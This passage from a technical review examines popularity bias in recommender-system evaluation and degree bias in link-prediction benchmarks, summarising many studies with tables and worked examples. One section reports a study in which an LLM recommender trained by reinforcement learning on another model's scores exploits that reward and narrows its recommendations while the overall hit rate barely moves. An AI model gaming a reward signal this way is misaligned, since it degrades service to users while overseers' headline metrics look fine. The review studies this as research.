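| RateYourMusic | 0.41 | 6.8% better | +10.8% | +20.1% | +17.2% |
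| Delicious | 0.66 | 1.2% better | −6.0% | +22.5% | +61.7% |

Precision fell on Delicious, although another value of λ improved all four measures there.

These results show that more variety doesn't always reduce accuracy. The evidence is fairly strong because the accuracy test hid links at random, which favoured popular films. But a trade-off remains. ProbS was not the most accurate method available, so there was room to improve on every measure at once. Once λ is at its most accurate setting, any further gain in novelty reduces accuracy. "Diversity" here means differences between users' lists and the unfamiliarity of the items, so the results don't measure variety within one person's list. Also, no users judged the recommendations.

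Another of their experiments gives a reason to be cautious about relative rank. On RateYourMusic, mixing some popularity into ProbS or HeatS improved relative rank by almost 30%, far more than the hybrid did. ProbS and HeatS give a score of zero to any item they can't reach through a shared user. Popularity puts those items in a sensible order, but most of them are so far down the list that no user would see the improvement.

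### Removing or discounting popular items

Other researchers train on all the records and then drop the popular items from the test. *Top-N recommendations in the presence of sparsity* (2015) describes the usual procedure, in which they order the items by number of ratings, split the test records into a popular "head" and a long tail, and score only the tail.

*Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin, 2010) gives the reason for scoring recommenders on less popular items. It found that a simple method with no personalisation could beat some common recommenders and almost match sophisticated ones. A very small number of the most popular items could skew the results, so the paper advised testers to choose the test set carefully.

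They also introduced PureSVD, a matrix factorisation method that later became a standard comparison. *Challenging the Long Tail Recommendation* (2012) found that the items it ranked highest also tended to be popular. In *EigenRec* (2015), Nikolakopoulos, Kalantzis and colleagues added a setting that controls how much popularity influences the model. They report better accuracy than several leading methods on both the standard test and the long-tail test.

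Long-tail scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers define the long tail differently. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) defines it as the least popular items that together account for 66% of interactions. Several recent papers define it as the least popular 80% of items. If those 80% of items have only 20% of the interactions, the 2021 paper's tail also includes items with another 46% of interactions, which count as popular under the other definition.

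A tester can also discount popular items gradually, for example by weighting each hit by 1/n^β, where n is the item's number of users. If β is 0, all hits count equally. If β is 0.5, a hit on a film with nine users counts ten times as much as a hit on a film with 900, and if β is 1, it counts 100 times as much. Steck's *Item popularity and recommendation accuracy* (2011) develops a similar adjustable measure and shows that it gives nearly unbiased estimates of accuracy if the data over-represent popular items in the way he assumes.

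Steck's experiments, which included a user study, suggested that people appreciate only a small tilt towards less popular items, if any. So a test that gives these items a very high weight may reflect what users want less accurately than the ordinary test it replaces.

Jannach and colleagues had tuned every algorithm for accuracy. Apart from the one that recommended only about 40 films, some accurate algorithms recommended mostly bestsellers. Different algorithms could also recommend very different films, and the top-ten lists from BPR and Funk-SVD shared only about 6% of their films on average. For one randomly chosen user, BPR suggested *Titanic*, *Shrek* and *Monsters, Inc.*, while Funk-SVD's list included *Schindler's List* and the less famous *Festen*. BPR's ten films had an average IMDb rating of 7.9, against 8.7 for Funk-SVD's. An accuracy score doesn't show which of these lists a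 shop is getting, though Jannach and colleagues note that some shops will want to promote blockbusters.

### Whether recent corrections cost accuracy

Researchers have since developed many ways to correct for popularity during training, and the older ones usually reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary tests. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (Pembek, Klenitskiy and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on five film, music and shopping datasets. With GRU4Rec, a recommender that predicts a user's next item from the order of earlier ones, all four raised novelty on every dataset, but NDCG at 10 fell in 16 of the 20 comparisons, by between 1% and 17%.

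Their own method, PR-entmax, usually improved both. It adds a popularity bonus to each item's score during training, so the rest of the model doesn't need to account for popularity as much, and removes the bonus when making recommendations. It also uses a "sparse" loss, which gives implausible items a probability of exactly zero, so training focuses on distinguishing the right item from plausible alternatives.

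The researchers also tested the sparse loss without the popularity bonus. The table shows changes relative to standard training for SASRec, another recommender that uses the order of past choices.

| Data | NDCG, sparse loss only | NDCG, PR-entmax | Novelty, sparse loss only | Novelty, PR-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | +18% | +18% | −7% | +17% |
| Tmall (shopping) | +4% | +4% | +4% | +7% |
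| Yambda (music) | +9% | +9% | +9% | +18% |
| Yoochoose (shopping) | +4% | +3% | −1% | +6% |
| Zvuk (music) | +6% | +2% | +9% | +20% |

The sparse loss accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Adding the popularity correction made no difference to accuracy on three datasets and reduced it on the other two. As with Zhou and colleagues' hybrid, whether the extra novelty appears to reduce accuracy depends on the baseline. Accuracy is no lower than with standard training, but it is sometimes lower than with the most accurate version available.

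Other researchers change the test as well as the method. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained their recommender on ordinary records but tested it mostly on data in which every item appeared equally often. Across six datasets, their method beat the best earlier one by an average of 14.8% in NDCG at 20. Compared with uncorrected training, it did moderately worse on popular items and much better on rare ones. It could therefore easily score lower on an ordinary test, where popular items appear more often.

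A balanced test, which includes every film equally often, is also biased because it gives less appealing films too much weight. Even if everybody tried every film, one that pleases 30% of people would collect ten times as many likes as one that pleases 3%.

Correcting for popularity can reduce accuracy, even on tests that favour rare items. Zhu and colleagues tried plain inverse propensity scoring, using each item's popularity to estimate its exposure. On Netflix data, recall at 10 fell from 0.094 to 0.064. They attribute the drop to poor estimates and extreme weights on some items. Their own method raised recall to 0.112 by mixing each estimate with the average for all items and introducing the correction gradually.

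Some researchers report no loss of accuracy. In *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of popular items in models that pass information along the user-item network, and report gains for both popular and niche items. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports that its own method improved both accuracy and fairness, while some rival corrections severely reduced accuracy on film data. Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods, so a small advantage is weak evidence that a method is better.

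### When training narrows the recommendations

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained the same system towards several targets. The system was a small language model that had already learned from Amazon customers' purchase histories. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding each suggestion with the score that a separate collaborative-filtering model gave it.

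On data for beauty products, the share of users whose next purchase appeared in the top ten fell only slightly, from 8.51% to 8.43%, but the number of different products ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. When Li and colleagues gave random rewards instead, that number was 1,313, so the extra training alone did not cause the drop. They used two datasets and two ways of encoding products. In all four combinations, accuracy fell by between 9% and 56% for users whose next purchase was a product of middling popularity.

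This was partly because the collaborative-filtering model gives some products high scores whoever the customer is. When Li and colleagues rewarded only each product's average score, only 32 products ranked first for any customer. When they subtracted that average from the reward, 1,830 products did, but the hit rate fell to 8.13%.

A developer who watched only the overall hit rate on the beauty data would have missed the damage. This is not quite a selection effect, because the model was trained to earn reward from another model rather than to raise the hit rate. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on exact matches with the user's next purchase, which is much closer to the hit rate. It improved accuracy in all four settings, but it did not always narrow what the system recommended. The number of different products ranked first rose on the beauty data, from 1,317 to 1,659 in one setting,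 and fell on the sports data, from 840 to 788.

### Popularity and the newer generative models

Many recent recommenders are generative, meaning that they produce a short code for the next item one token at a time, as a language model produces words. The main alternative, dense retrieval, represents users' histories and items as points in the same space and picks the items closest to the user's history.

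*Revisiting Generative vs. Dense Retrieval* (Tu, Liu and Sun, 2026) compared the two methods on purchases of toys from Amazon, using the same trained model for both. On the smaller of two datasets, dense retrieval had the user's next purchase in its top 50 for 22.8% of users, against 16.7% for generative retrieval. Generative retrieval scored higher on the value of the best relevant item in the list, where value combines an item's popularity, its star rating and the size of its brand.

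Among users for whom the generative method won, popularity accounted for 49.8% of its lead on the smaller dataset and 65.4% on the larger. The researchers then reordered the dense method's candidates using the items' values, which are the same for every user. This put the dense method ahead on the value measure and reduced its recall only to 21.0%.

That result was partly guaranteed, because the correction used the same values as the measure. Still, it shows that the generative method's lead need not come from modeling individual users better. It can't explain why dense retrieval found more of the actual purchases.

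Families of models differ in more than how they handle popular items. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026) found that generative models did better on cases that required generalisation, while models with a separate identifier for each item did better on cases they could solve by memorising patterns. Newer models also don't always favour popular items more than older ones do. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) cites an experiment with films in which a simple recommender built on a general-purpose language model showed less popularity bias than conventional methods.

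### Whether rare items are just harder

Every method should score lower on rare items because there are few records to learn from, so a low score on them is not in itself a sign of bias. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* reports that matrix factorisation's niche suggestions were often noisy, because training had seldom adjusted the numbers for those items. Zhou and colleagues made those records even scarcer in their second test by removing about half the links to the rarer films. As expected, all four methods did worse on it.

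In the embeddings paper, a version of matrix factorisation that also used information from an item's neighbours gave better recommendations from the long tail. The rare items and the records were the same, so the missing accuracy was due partly to the method and not only to the difficulty of the items.

*Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests generative models that keep the 50 most probable partial codes at each step and discard the rest. A rare item usually shares the start of its code with more popular ones, and the model drops it if that start is improbable overall. Only 5–12% of the rare items that users chose next were among the final 50 candidates, which gives some idea of how much a better method could recover.

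Huang and colleagues then added 25 rare items to each user's candidates, the ones that appeared most often alongside the user's past items in other people's histories. In each of four settings, this brought in between 98 and 159 more of the right answers, but the model put at most nine of them in the top ten. When they also used these co-occurrence counts to rank the candidates, the hit rate on rare items rose by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points. The overall hit rate stayed the same in one setting and rose in the other three.

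The co-occurrence counts came from the same records the model had trained on, so a shortage of data can't explain all of its failures. It may still explain most of them on some catalogues. In two Amazon datasets, co-occurrence placed fewer than 10% of the rare items the model had missed in the user's top 50 rare items. In LastFM's music data, it placed about a quarter of them there.

The fairest way to account for differences in difficulty is to compare methods on items of similar popularity. *Retrieve-then-Adapt* (2026), for example, divides items into four groups by how often they appear in the training data and reports the NDCG of its method and a standard one for each group. The new method made substantial gains on the least popular group, so its higher average did not come only from popular items. But even this breakdown can count a recommendation of a rare item as correct only if the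 user came across the item and left a record.

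## Checking recommender rankings against fuller records of what users like

Scoring only the rarer films, or giving them extra weight, changes how much each recorded opinion counts but adds no new opinions. The same records can't show whether HeatS's win on the rarer films or its last place on the ordinary test better reflects what users want. The correct weights depend on how often people came across each film, which most datasets don't record.

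Krichene and Rendle found that ranking items against a random sample of the catalogue gave different results from ranking them against all of it, and concluded that the sampled test was biased. But Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, note that the sampled test could be the more accurate one if sampling offsets a fault in the records. To find out which test is more accurate, researchers need separate data that depend less on what users happened to see.

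### Asking about items that users did not choose

Four datasets pair ordinary records with fuller or more random ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary records | Fuller records |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 (songs) | About 300,000 ratings of 1,000 songs by 15,400 users | 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs |
| Coat (coats in a simulated shop) | 290 users each rated 24 coats of their own choice | The same users each rated 16 random coats out of 300 |
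| KuaiRec (short videos) | 12.5 million viewing records for 7,176 users and 10,728 videos | Viewing records for 99.6% of the pairs between 1,411 users and 3,327 videos |
| Extended MovieLens (films) | 31.7 million ratings of 31,272 films | 31,236 judgments by 51 users |

When people rate randomly selected items, their taste and exposure don't affect which items get a rating, but the ratings are sparse. Each person in the Yahoo! sample rated only 1% of the songs.

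Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, instead filled in almost a whole table of users and videos. They started with users and videos from the app Kuaishou that already had many viewings in common, then inserted the missing videos into those users' feeds over 15 days. The remaining 0.4% of pairs are missing because some users had blocked certain authors. The researchers admit that choosing the data to get a nearly full table introduces some popularity bias.

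Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, pooled the suggestions of 22 recommenders for each of 51 MovieLens users. Each user judged about 670 films using a poster, a plot summary and a few other details. The main question was how interested they were in watching each film, so the answers don't show whether they would have enjoyed it.

Smucker and Chamani then ranked the 22 recommenders for the same 51 people, first by hidden ratings and then by the new judgments. A recommender that lists the films with the most ratings fell from 11th place to 19th. The other recommenders moved by 2.2 places on average, and the top four kept their order. A list based on average ratings overtook the popularity list, as Cañamares and Castells' theory would predict.

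The people and the scoring formula were the same in both tests, so this is fairly direct evidence that the ordinary test overrated popularity. The same system came first in both tests, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants the best one.

Rewarding recommenders only for unfamiliar films would have been a serious mistake, because the one that did best on films users had never heard of did worst on users' overall interest in watching.

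### Comparing 27 ordinary tests with the fuller data

Parajuli and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one test ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

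The researchers trained 45 models, from a popularity list to several kinds of matrix factorisation. For some models, they also varied the minimum rating used for training. This gave 97 configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec.

The researchers scored each configuration with NDCG on ordinary hidden records, using 27 test designs that combined three sets of competing items, three list lengths and three rules for how much a rating or viewing counted. They then scored the same configurations on the fuller data and compared the rankings.

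| What the fuller test counted | Lowest tau of the 27 designs | Highest tau |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, at least "very interested", top 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| MovieLens, at least "very interested", top 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| MovieLens, at least "interested", top 10 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| KuaiRec, watched twice, top 10 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| KuaiRec, watched twice, top 100 | −0.59 | −0.21 |

A tau of 0.29 means that the two tests agree on about 64% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance, and a tau of 0.43 means that they agree on about 71%. For films that users were at least "interested" in, every design's 95% confidence interval for top-ten lists included zero. On KuaiRec, every correlation was negative whatever the researchers counted as a success, so the model that did better on the ordinary test usually did worse on the fuller data.

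The best MovieLens model on the users' judgments was a version of BiasedSVD, a matrix factorisation method, with an NDCG of 0.323 for top-ten lists. It came no higher than 23rd under any ordinary test design, and 40th under the one that agreed best with those judgments. The winner under that design was a version of fsSLIM, which learns how strongly a user's past choices point to other films. It came third on the users' judgments, with an NDCG of 0.242, a quarter lower than the best model's.

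The top five models on KuaiRec's fuller data ranked between 17th and 44th on the ordinary test. One of them, Bias, recommends the videos with the highest average watch ratio, which is viewing time divided by the video's length. Its NDCG was 0.654 on the fuller data and 0.0 on the ordinary test. The ordinary test used only five hidden videos per user at a time, from a catalogue of more than 10,000, so a list full of videos that a user would watch twice could score zero if it included none of those five.

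### Why the rankings might disagree

Parajuli and colleagues found clear rank reversals but did not isolate the cause. Popularity could have contributed, as could several other differences between the tests.

On KuaiRec, they treated watch ratios as ratings, which may have hurt the models designed for ratings. Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, also compared an ordinary KuaiRec test with the fuller table, but used nine models that learn from interactions instead of ratings. The correlations were weak but positive (tau between 0.14 and 0.29). This suggests that the negative results depend partly on the choice of models, although the two studies also split the data differently.

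The way Gao and colleagues built KuaiRec could also lower the correlation. They excluded every user-video pair in the fuller table from the ordinary records, so that nobody could train and test a model on the same viewings. The ordinary test therefore can't count any of the table's 3,327 videos as a hit for the 1,411 users in that table, about a fifth of all users. A model that recommends those videos to those users scores lower on the ordinary test but may score higher on the fuller one.

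On MovieLens, the two tests involved different people. The 51 judges were enthusiasts who had rated 1,425 films on average, compared with 191 for a random sample of 10,000 other users. Smucker and Chamani ran the same kind of ordinary test on both groups, and the two rankings of the 22 recommenders had a tau of 0.79. The difference in users can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

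The MovieLens judgments may themselves favour popular films. A film could enter the pool only if one of the 22 recommenders suggested it, and a new model gets no credit for recommending a good film outside the pool. Smucker and Chamani had also removed films with fewer than ten ratings before making the recommendations. Removing these and some other titles, such as television series, left 31,272 of the original 87,585 films. Parajuli and colleagues suspect that these choices increased the agreement between the ordinary and fuller tests.

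Gao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of popularity by deleting parts of the nearly full KuaiRec table and using what remained to test eight conversational recommenders, some of which ask users questions before making suggestions. When each simulated user wanted one particular video, deleting records at random did not change the recommenders' ranking. When popular videos were more likely to stay in the table, a recommender that lists popular videos did well with few records and worse as more records were kept.

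The popularity list's advantage came from the rule for keeping records, since nothing else had changed. But the other seven methods hardly moved in the rankings. When each user would accept several different videos, even random deletions changed the rankings, so missing data can change which method ranks first without any popularity bias.

### Dividing by the chance of being recorded

Inverse propensity scoring, which divides each recorded result by its chance of entering the record, is one proposed repair for ordinary tests. For a system's average error, the formula is:

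estimated error = (1/N) × the sum, over recorded ratings, of (error on that rating / probability of recording it)

N is the number of all possible user–item pairs, including the unrecorded ones. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and none is zero.

A single estimate can still be far off. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 users would like the popular film and 300 would like the niche one. Suppose each like for the popular film still has a one-in-two chance of being recorded, but each like for the niche film has a one-in-a-hundred chance instead of one in ten. The popular film gets about 100 recorded likes, each counted twice, and its estimate usually falls between 172 and 228.

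The niche film gets three recorded likes on average, each counted 100 times. It has about a 20% chance of getting one or none, which puts the estimate at 100 or below, and about an 18% chance of getting five or more, which puts it at 500 or above. The correction removes the bias against the niche film but still often ranks the two films in the wrong order.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested a version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. If a sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted records, both the top and the bottom of the fraction rise, so the estimate changes less. For one set of flawed predictions, this version cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012 but introduced a small bias. Neither version corrects for errors in the probabilities.

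### Four films that changed the winner

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, tested this correction and a simpler one. They separated a few items with very many ratings from the rest and scored each group separately. On MovieLens, they compared BPR with WMF, a form of matrix factorisation.

| MovieLens test ratings | BPR | WMF |
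|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| The 99% of ratings outside the four most-rated films | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The 1% of ratings for those four films | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR scored highest overall because of four films. It seems to have placed them near the top of users' lists, where hits count most in NDCG.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known medical example that Jadidinejad and colleagues cite, one treatment for kidney stones had the higher success rate for both small and large stones but the lower rate overall, because doctors used it mostly on the harder cases. In the MovieLens result, each model does better on one of the two groups, so it is not a Simpson's paradox in this strict sense.

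Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that any reasonable test should rank WMF above BPR, because WMF does better on 99% of the ratings. They therefore score each group separately and weight the scores by the groups' shares of ratings. This gives BPR 0.99 × 0.339 + 0.01 × 0.695 = 0.343 and WMF 0.351. But if users really love those four films, recommending them is useful, and MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films that could show whether they do.

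The Yahoo! R3 data show a real reversal. BPR beat a matrix factorisation model on the ordinary test, by 0.270 to 0.266, but lost by 0.218 to 0.250 when the researchers left out five songs. It also lost on the random ratings, by 0.169 to 0.172, though few listeners would notice such a small gap.

The broader test used 104 models. The researchers ranked them by each method and calculated Kendall's tau with the ranking from random ratings.

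| Test method | Yahoo!, all places | Yahoo!, top 5 | Coat, all places | Coat, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Two groups, weighted by share of ratings | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Most-rated items left out | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Inverse propensity scoring made no statistically significant difference to the ordinary test. The researchers attribute this to unstable weights and poorly estimated probabilities. Scoring the two groups separately helped more, but not at every list length. Leaving out the most-rated items worked best on Coat, but was much worse than making no adjustment for the top five songs on Yahoo!.

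### Choosing the competing items

Another possible repair is to change which items the hidden ones are ranked against. Some researchers save computing time by ranking a user's hidden films against a sample of others, called decoys, instead of the full catalogue. If they draw decoys with equal probability, most will be obscure, while the hidden film is usually popular. Ranking by popularity can then put a hidden film like *Titanic* above nearly all its decoys without using any data about the user.

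Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, found this pattern in film and music data. As they added decoys, most recommenders' scores fell steadily, but two that favour popular items kept high scores. The effect was strongest on a MovieLens dataset in which a few films had most of the ratings. When the researchers drew each decoy with a probability proportional to its number of ratings, all the recommenders' scores fell in a similar way.

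They also simulated users whose full preferences they knew. Ranking the full catalogue on partial records gave scores well below the true ones, and both kinds of sampling brought the scores closer. However, ranking fewer items tends to raise every recommender's score, so sampling can offset an underestimate without ordering the recommenders more accurately.

Parajuli and colleagues tested the ranking of recommenders directly. For top-ten lists on MovieLens, using 1,000 decoys drawn by popularity gave a tau of 0.29, compared with 0.26 for the full catalogue under otherwise identical settings. For top-100 lists, the same decoys gave 0.18, compared with 0.43 for the full catalogue. On KuaiRec, no method of choosing decoys produced a positive correlation.

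### Asking a language model for the missing opinions

Researchers can also try to fill the gaps in the record. Gao and colleagues made nine tests by randomly deleting different amounts of the KuaiRec table, then filled the gaps with a form of matrix factorisation. The results were mixed. When they ranked recommenders by success rate, one had the wrong rank in five of the nine tests before they filled the gaps and in none afterwards. Another had the wrong rank in three tests before and eight afterwards.

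Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, used the language model Llama 4 Scout to rate recommended items that had no rating in the test data. Before rating them, the model summarised each user's tastes from past ratings and wrote instructions for judging new items. Otero then calculated how much adding the model's ratings changed Kendall's tau between the recommenders' NDCG scores and the average popularity of the items they recommended.

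| What the language model read about the user | Change in tau, MovieLens | Change in tau, Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and instructions | −0.14 | +0.18 |
| Past ratings | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| Both | −0.20 | +0.06 |

A change of −0.20 means that about one in ten pairs of recommenders switched from matching the popularity order to opposing it. With average precision, another ranking score, the change on MovieLens was −0.21 when the model was given both kinds of information but +0.04 when it was given only past ratings. Otero suggests that a list of well-known titles may lead the model to approve other well-known titles.

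On Goodbooks, the link between NDCG and popularity became stronger. That dataset contains only 10,000 very popular books, so any new approval goes to a book that is already popular.

A weaker link with popularity doesn't show that the new ranking is better. If people like popular films, a perfect test would keep some of the link, and random answers could also weaken it. Otero compared the model's answers with real ratings. Given both kinds of information, the model was off by 0.91 stars on average but ranked the recommenders in almost the same order as the real ratings did. Those ratings covered only films that users had chosen to watch and rate, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the model is on films they hadn't rated.

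Que and colleagues checked a language model's judgments against fuller data, but did not measure the link with popularity. The model, a version of Qwen3, read descriptions of a user's past items and of each recommended item. They instructed it to reject a recommendation unless the evidence for a match was very strong.

On KuaiRec, tau with the fuller test rose from 0.14–0.29 to 0.43–0.71, depending on the score and list length. On Coat, tau for NDCG on top-three lists rose from −0.57 to 0.64. The smallest improvement was for recall on KuaiRec's top-50 lists, from 0.29 to 0.43.

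This is better evidence than a weaker link with popularity, because the fuller data include items that users did not choose. But with only nine recommenders, tau can change a lot when a few pairs change order. The method also needs text about each item, so the researchers could not use Yahoo! R3, which identifies its songs only by number. It needs enough of each user's history too. When the researchers kept only 10% of each Coat user's history (one or two coats), tau for NDCG at 5 fell from 0.57 to −0.21.

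## Link prediction benchmarks that reward counting connections

When a tester draws decoy films with equal probability, most of them are obscure, so a plain popularity list can do well. The standard test for link prediction has a similar weakness. The tester hides some of a network's links and draws an equal number of unlinked pairs at random. A method's AUC is the chance that it scores a hidden link above an unlinked pair. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* that a method can do well on this test using only the product of the two nodes' degrees (the number of links each has).

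### Why multiplying two degrees works

Suppose a social network has 10,000 members. A thousand of them have 50 friends each, and the other 9,000 have five each. A member picked at random has a 10% chance of having 50 friends. But if we pick a friendship at random, and then one of the two people in it, the chance is 53%, because members with 50 friends fill 50,000 of the 95,000 places in friendships.

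If nothing except these totals affects who befriends whom, the pairs divide up as follows.

| Pair | Product of degrees | Share of friendships | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two well-connected members | 2,500 | 28% | 1% |
| One well-connected member, one other | 250 | 50% | 18% |
| Two other members | 25 | 22% | 81% |

Only about one pair in a thousand are friends, so the last column also describes the unlinked pairs. Ranking pairs by the product of their degrees gives an AUC of 0.82, counting ties as half, even though this network has no structure beyond its degrees.

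Real degrees vary more smoothly. Aiyappa and colleagues work out the AUC for degrees that follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

- In a random unlinked pair, each node's log-degree has mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- A random link ends at a node with probability proportional to the node's degree. Multiplying a bell curve in x by eˣ moves its centre up by σ² and leaves its width unchanged, so the log-degree at the end of a link has mean μ + σ².
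- Multiplying two degrees adds their logarithms. The sum has mean 2μ + 2σ² for a link and 2μ for an unlinked pair, and its variance is 2σ² in both cases.
- The difference between the two sums has mean 2σ² and variance 4σ², so its standard deviation is 2σ.

The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(2σ²/2σ) = Φ(σ). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The paper gives the result as an integral, which simplifies to Φ(σ).

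| σ | Degree one standard deviation above the median | AUC of the degree product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as the median | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times the median | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times the median | 0.93 |
| 2 | 7.4 times the median | 0.98 |

The average degree cancels out, so the result depends only on how unequal the nodes' degrees are. The formula assumes that few pairs of nodes are linked and that the degrees of two linked nodes are unrelated. A network in which hubs mostly link to nodes with few links would give a different figure.

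Degree is real evidence of a link, so it is legitimate for a method to use it. In the social network above, two well-connected members are a hundred times as likely to be friends as two of the others, so anyone guessing whether a random pair are friends should take degree into account.

A high AUC on random pairs doesn't show that multiplying degrees makes good friend suggestions. When a site suggests friends to Ann, her own degree is the same in every candidate pair, so multiplying degrees ranks everyone else by number of friends. Every member gets the same list, minus the friends they already have. This is the popularity ranking from the recommender tests.

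### Matching the degrees of linked and unlinked pairs

Aiyappa and colleagues propose a fix that changes only how the tester draws the unlinked pairs. The tester makes a list in which each node appears as many times as it has links, then draws two entries at random. If they are different nodes with no link between them, they become a test pair. Otherwise, the tester draws again. In the social network above, each well-connected member would appear 50 times and each of the others five times, so 53% of draws would pick a well-connected member, the same share as in real friendships.

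The 2024 preprint of the paper compares 26 methods on 90 networks under both kinds of sampling. The methods include one that uses only node degree and several graph neural networks, which build a description of each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours.

| Method | Rank with random unlinked pairs | Rank with degree-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree only | 13th | 26th |
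| GCN (graph convolutional network) | 14th | 2nd |
| GIN (graph isomorphism network) | 9th | 20th |

With random pairs, the degree-only method had an average AUC of 0.83 and beat about half of the methods, including the GCN. With matched pairs, its average fell to 0.54.

The degree-only method's last place is weak evidence, because the new test removes the one thing that method measures. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' test on rarer films guaranteed that the popularity list would score zero. The changes among the other methods are better evidence, because the sampling did not force them. The GCN may have risen and the GIN fallen because a GIN adds up the information from a node's neighbours, which preserves how many there are, while a GCN takes something closer to an average.

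The degree-matched test can also overcorrect. If people really do prefer to connect with well-connected people, a method deserves some credit for using that preference, but the test removes most of that credit along with the sampling artefact. It measures only how well a method predicts links beyond what degree explains.

Bi, Bian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain matters* that researchers often call an algorithm "universally optimal" based on a plain average over networks from different fields, even though links form very differently in social networks than in, say, food webs. A method that ranks second on average over 90 networks may still be a poor choice for a particular kind of network.

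Aiyappa and colleagues also trained models on the matched pairs. A graph neural network usually learns by telling real links from random unlinked pairs, so learning degrees can reduce its training error as well as raise its test score. They report that training on matched pairs reduced this overfitting to degree and helped models learn other structure in the network. Only the training target changes, so this is close to the comparison needed to test for a selection effect. It shows that the usual target pushes models towards degree, but it doesn't measure which people or items lose as a result.

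### The degree shortcut in two later studies

The problem is extreme in one network of dark-web sites. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,067 links between 383 sites on Tor, a network that hides where sites are hosted. Two groups of directory sites supplied 94.8% of the links, and 75.5% of the sites linked to no other site.

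The links have a direction, so the degree-only score multiplies the number of links out of the source by the number of links into the target. About three quarters of random unlinked pairs start at a site with no outgoing links, so they score zero. A method can therefore rule out most unlinked pairs using only the source.

| How the researchers chose unlinked pairs | AUC of the degree-only method |
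|---|---|
| At random | 0.976 |
| Degree-corrected sampling | 0.665 |
| Same source as a real link, target with similar in-degree | 0.550 |

Degree-corrected sampling left a sizeable advantage here because it did not fully match the degrees of linked and unlinked pairs. The stricter rule kept the source of each hidden link and replaced its target with an unlinked site that had a similar number of incoming links. This removed all of the difference in degree between sources and most of it between targets.

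Novák and colleagues had first tried to make the test harder by choosing unlinked pairs that looked plausible from the network's structure or from the sites' text, but the degree-only method's AUC rose to 0.985 and 0.989. Choosing difficult-looking pairs without checking their degrees can therefore make the shortcut more effective.

The data contained useful information beyond degree. A simple statistical model that combined network features with the sites' text scored 0.967 in an early test with random pairs, slightly below the degree-only method's 0.978. On the strictest test it scored 0.672, well above the degree-only method. Two graph autoencoders, which compress each site into a short vector and try to reconstruct the links from these vectors, reached 0.899 and 0.906. A researcher who used only random pairs could have concluded that text and network structure added nothing.

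The shortcut is weaker on more ordinary networks. In *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), the degree-only method averaged 0.774 on eight networks, while the best version of the paper's new method averaged 0.926. The new method starts with the number of neighbours two nodes share and raises the score of pairs whose nodes are important in the network as a whole.

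Under a degree-corrected test, the new method's gains over plain shared-neighbour scores became losses. Its higher AUC also didn't produce more correct links at the top of the ranking. Part of the AUC gain comes from ranking pairs without a shared neighbour by importance, much as popularity helped ProbS and HeatS with items they couldn't reach.

Zhang and Zhao also retested an earlier method that used PageRank, Google's measure of the importance of web pages. On undirected networks, PageRank ranks nodes in almost the same order as degree does, with a correlation above 0.89. The researchers tested seven simple scores, six based on shared neighbours and one the degree product. When they compared every method on the same unlinked pairs, the reported improvement did not hold for six of the seven scores.

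### Scoring each node's own list

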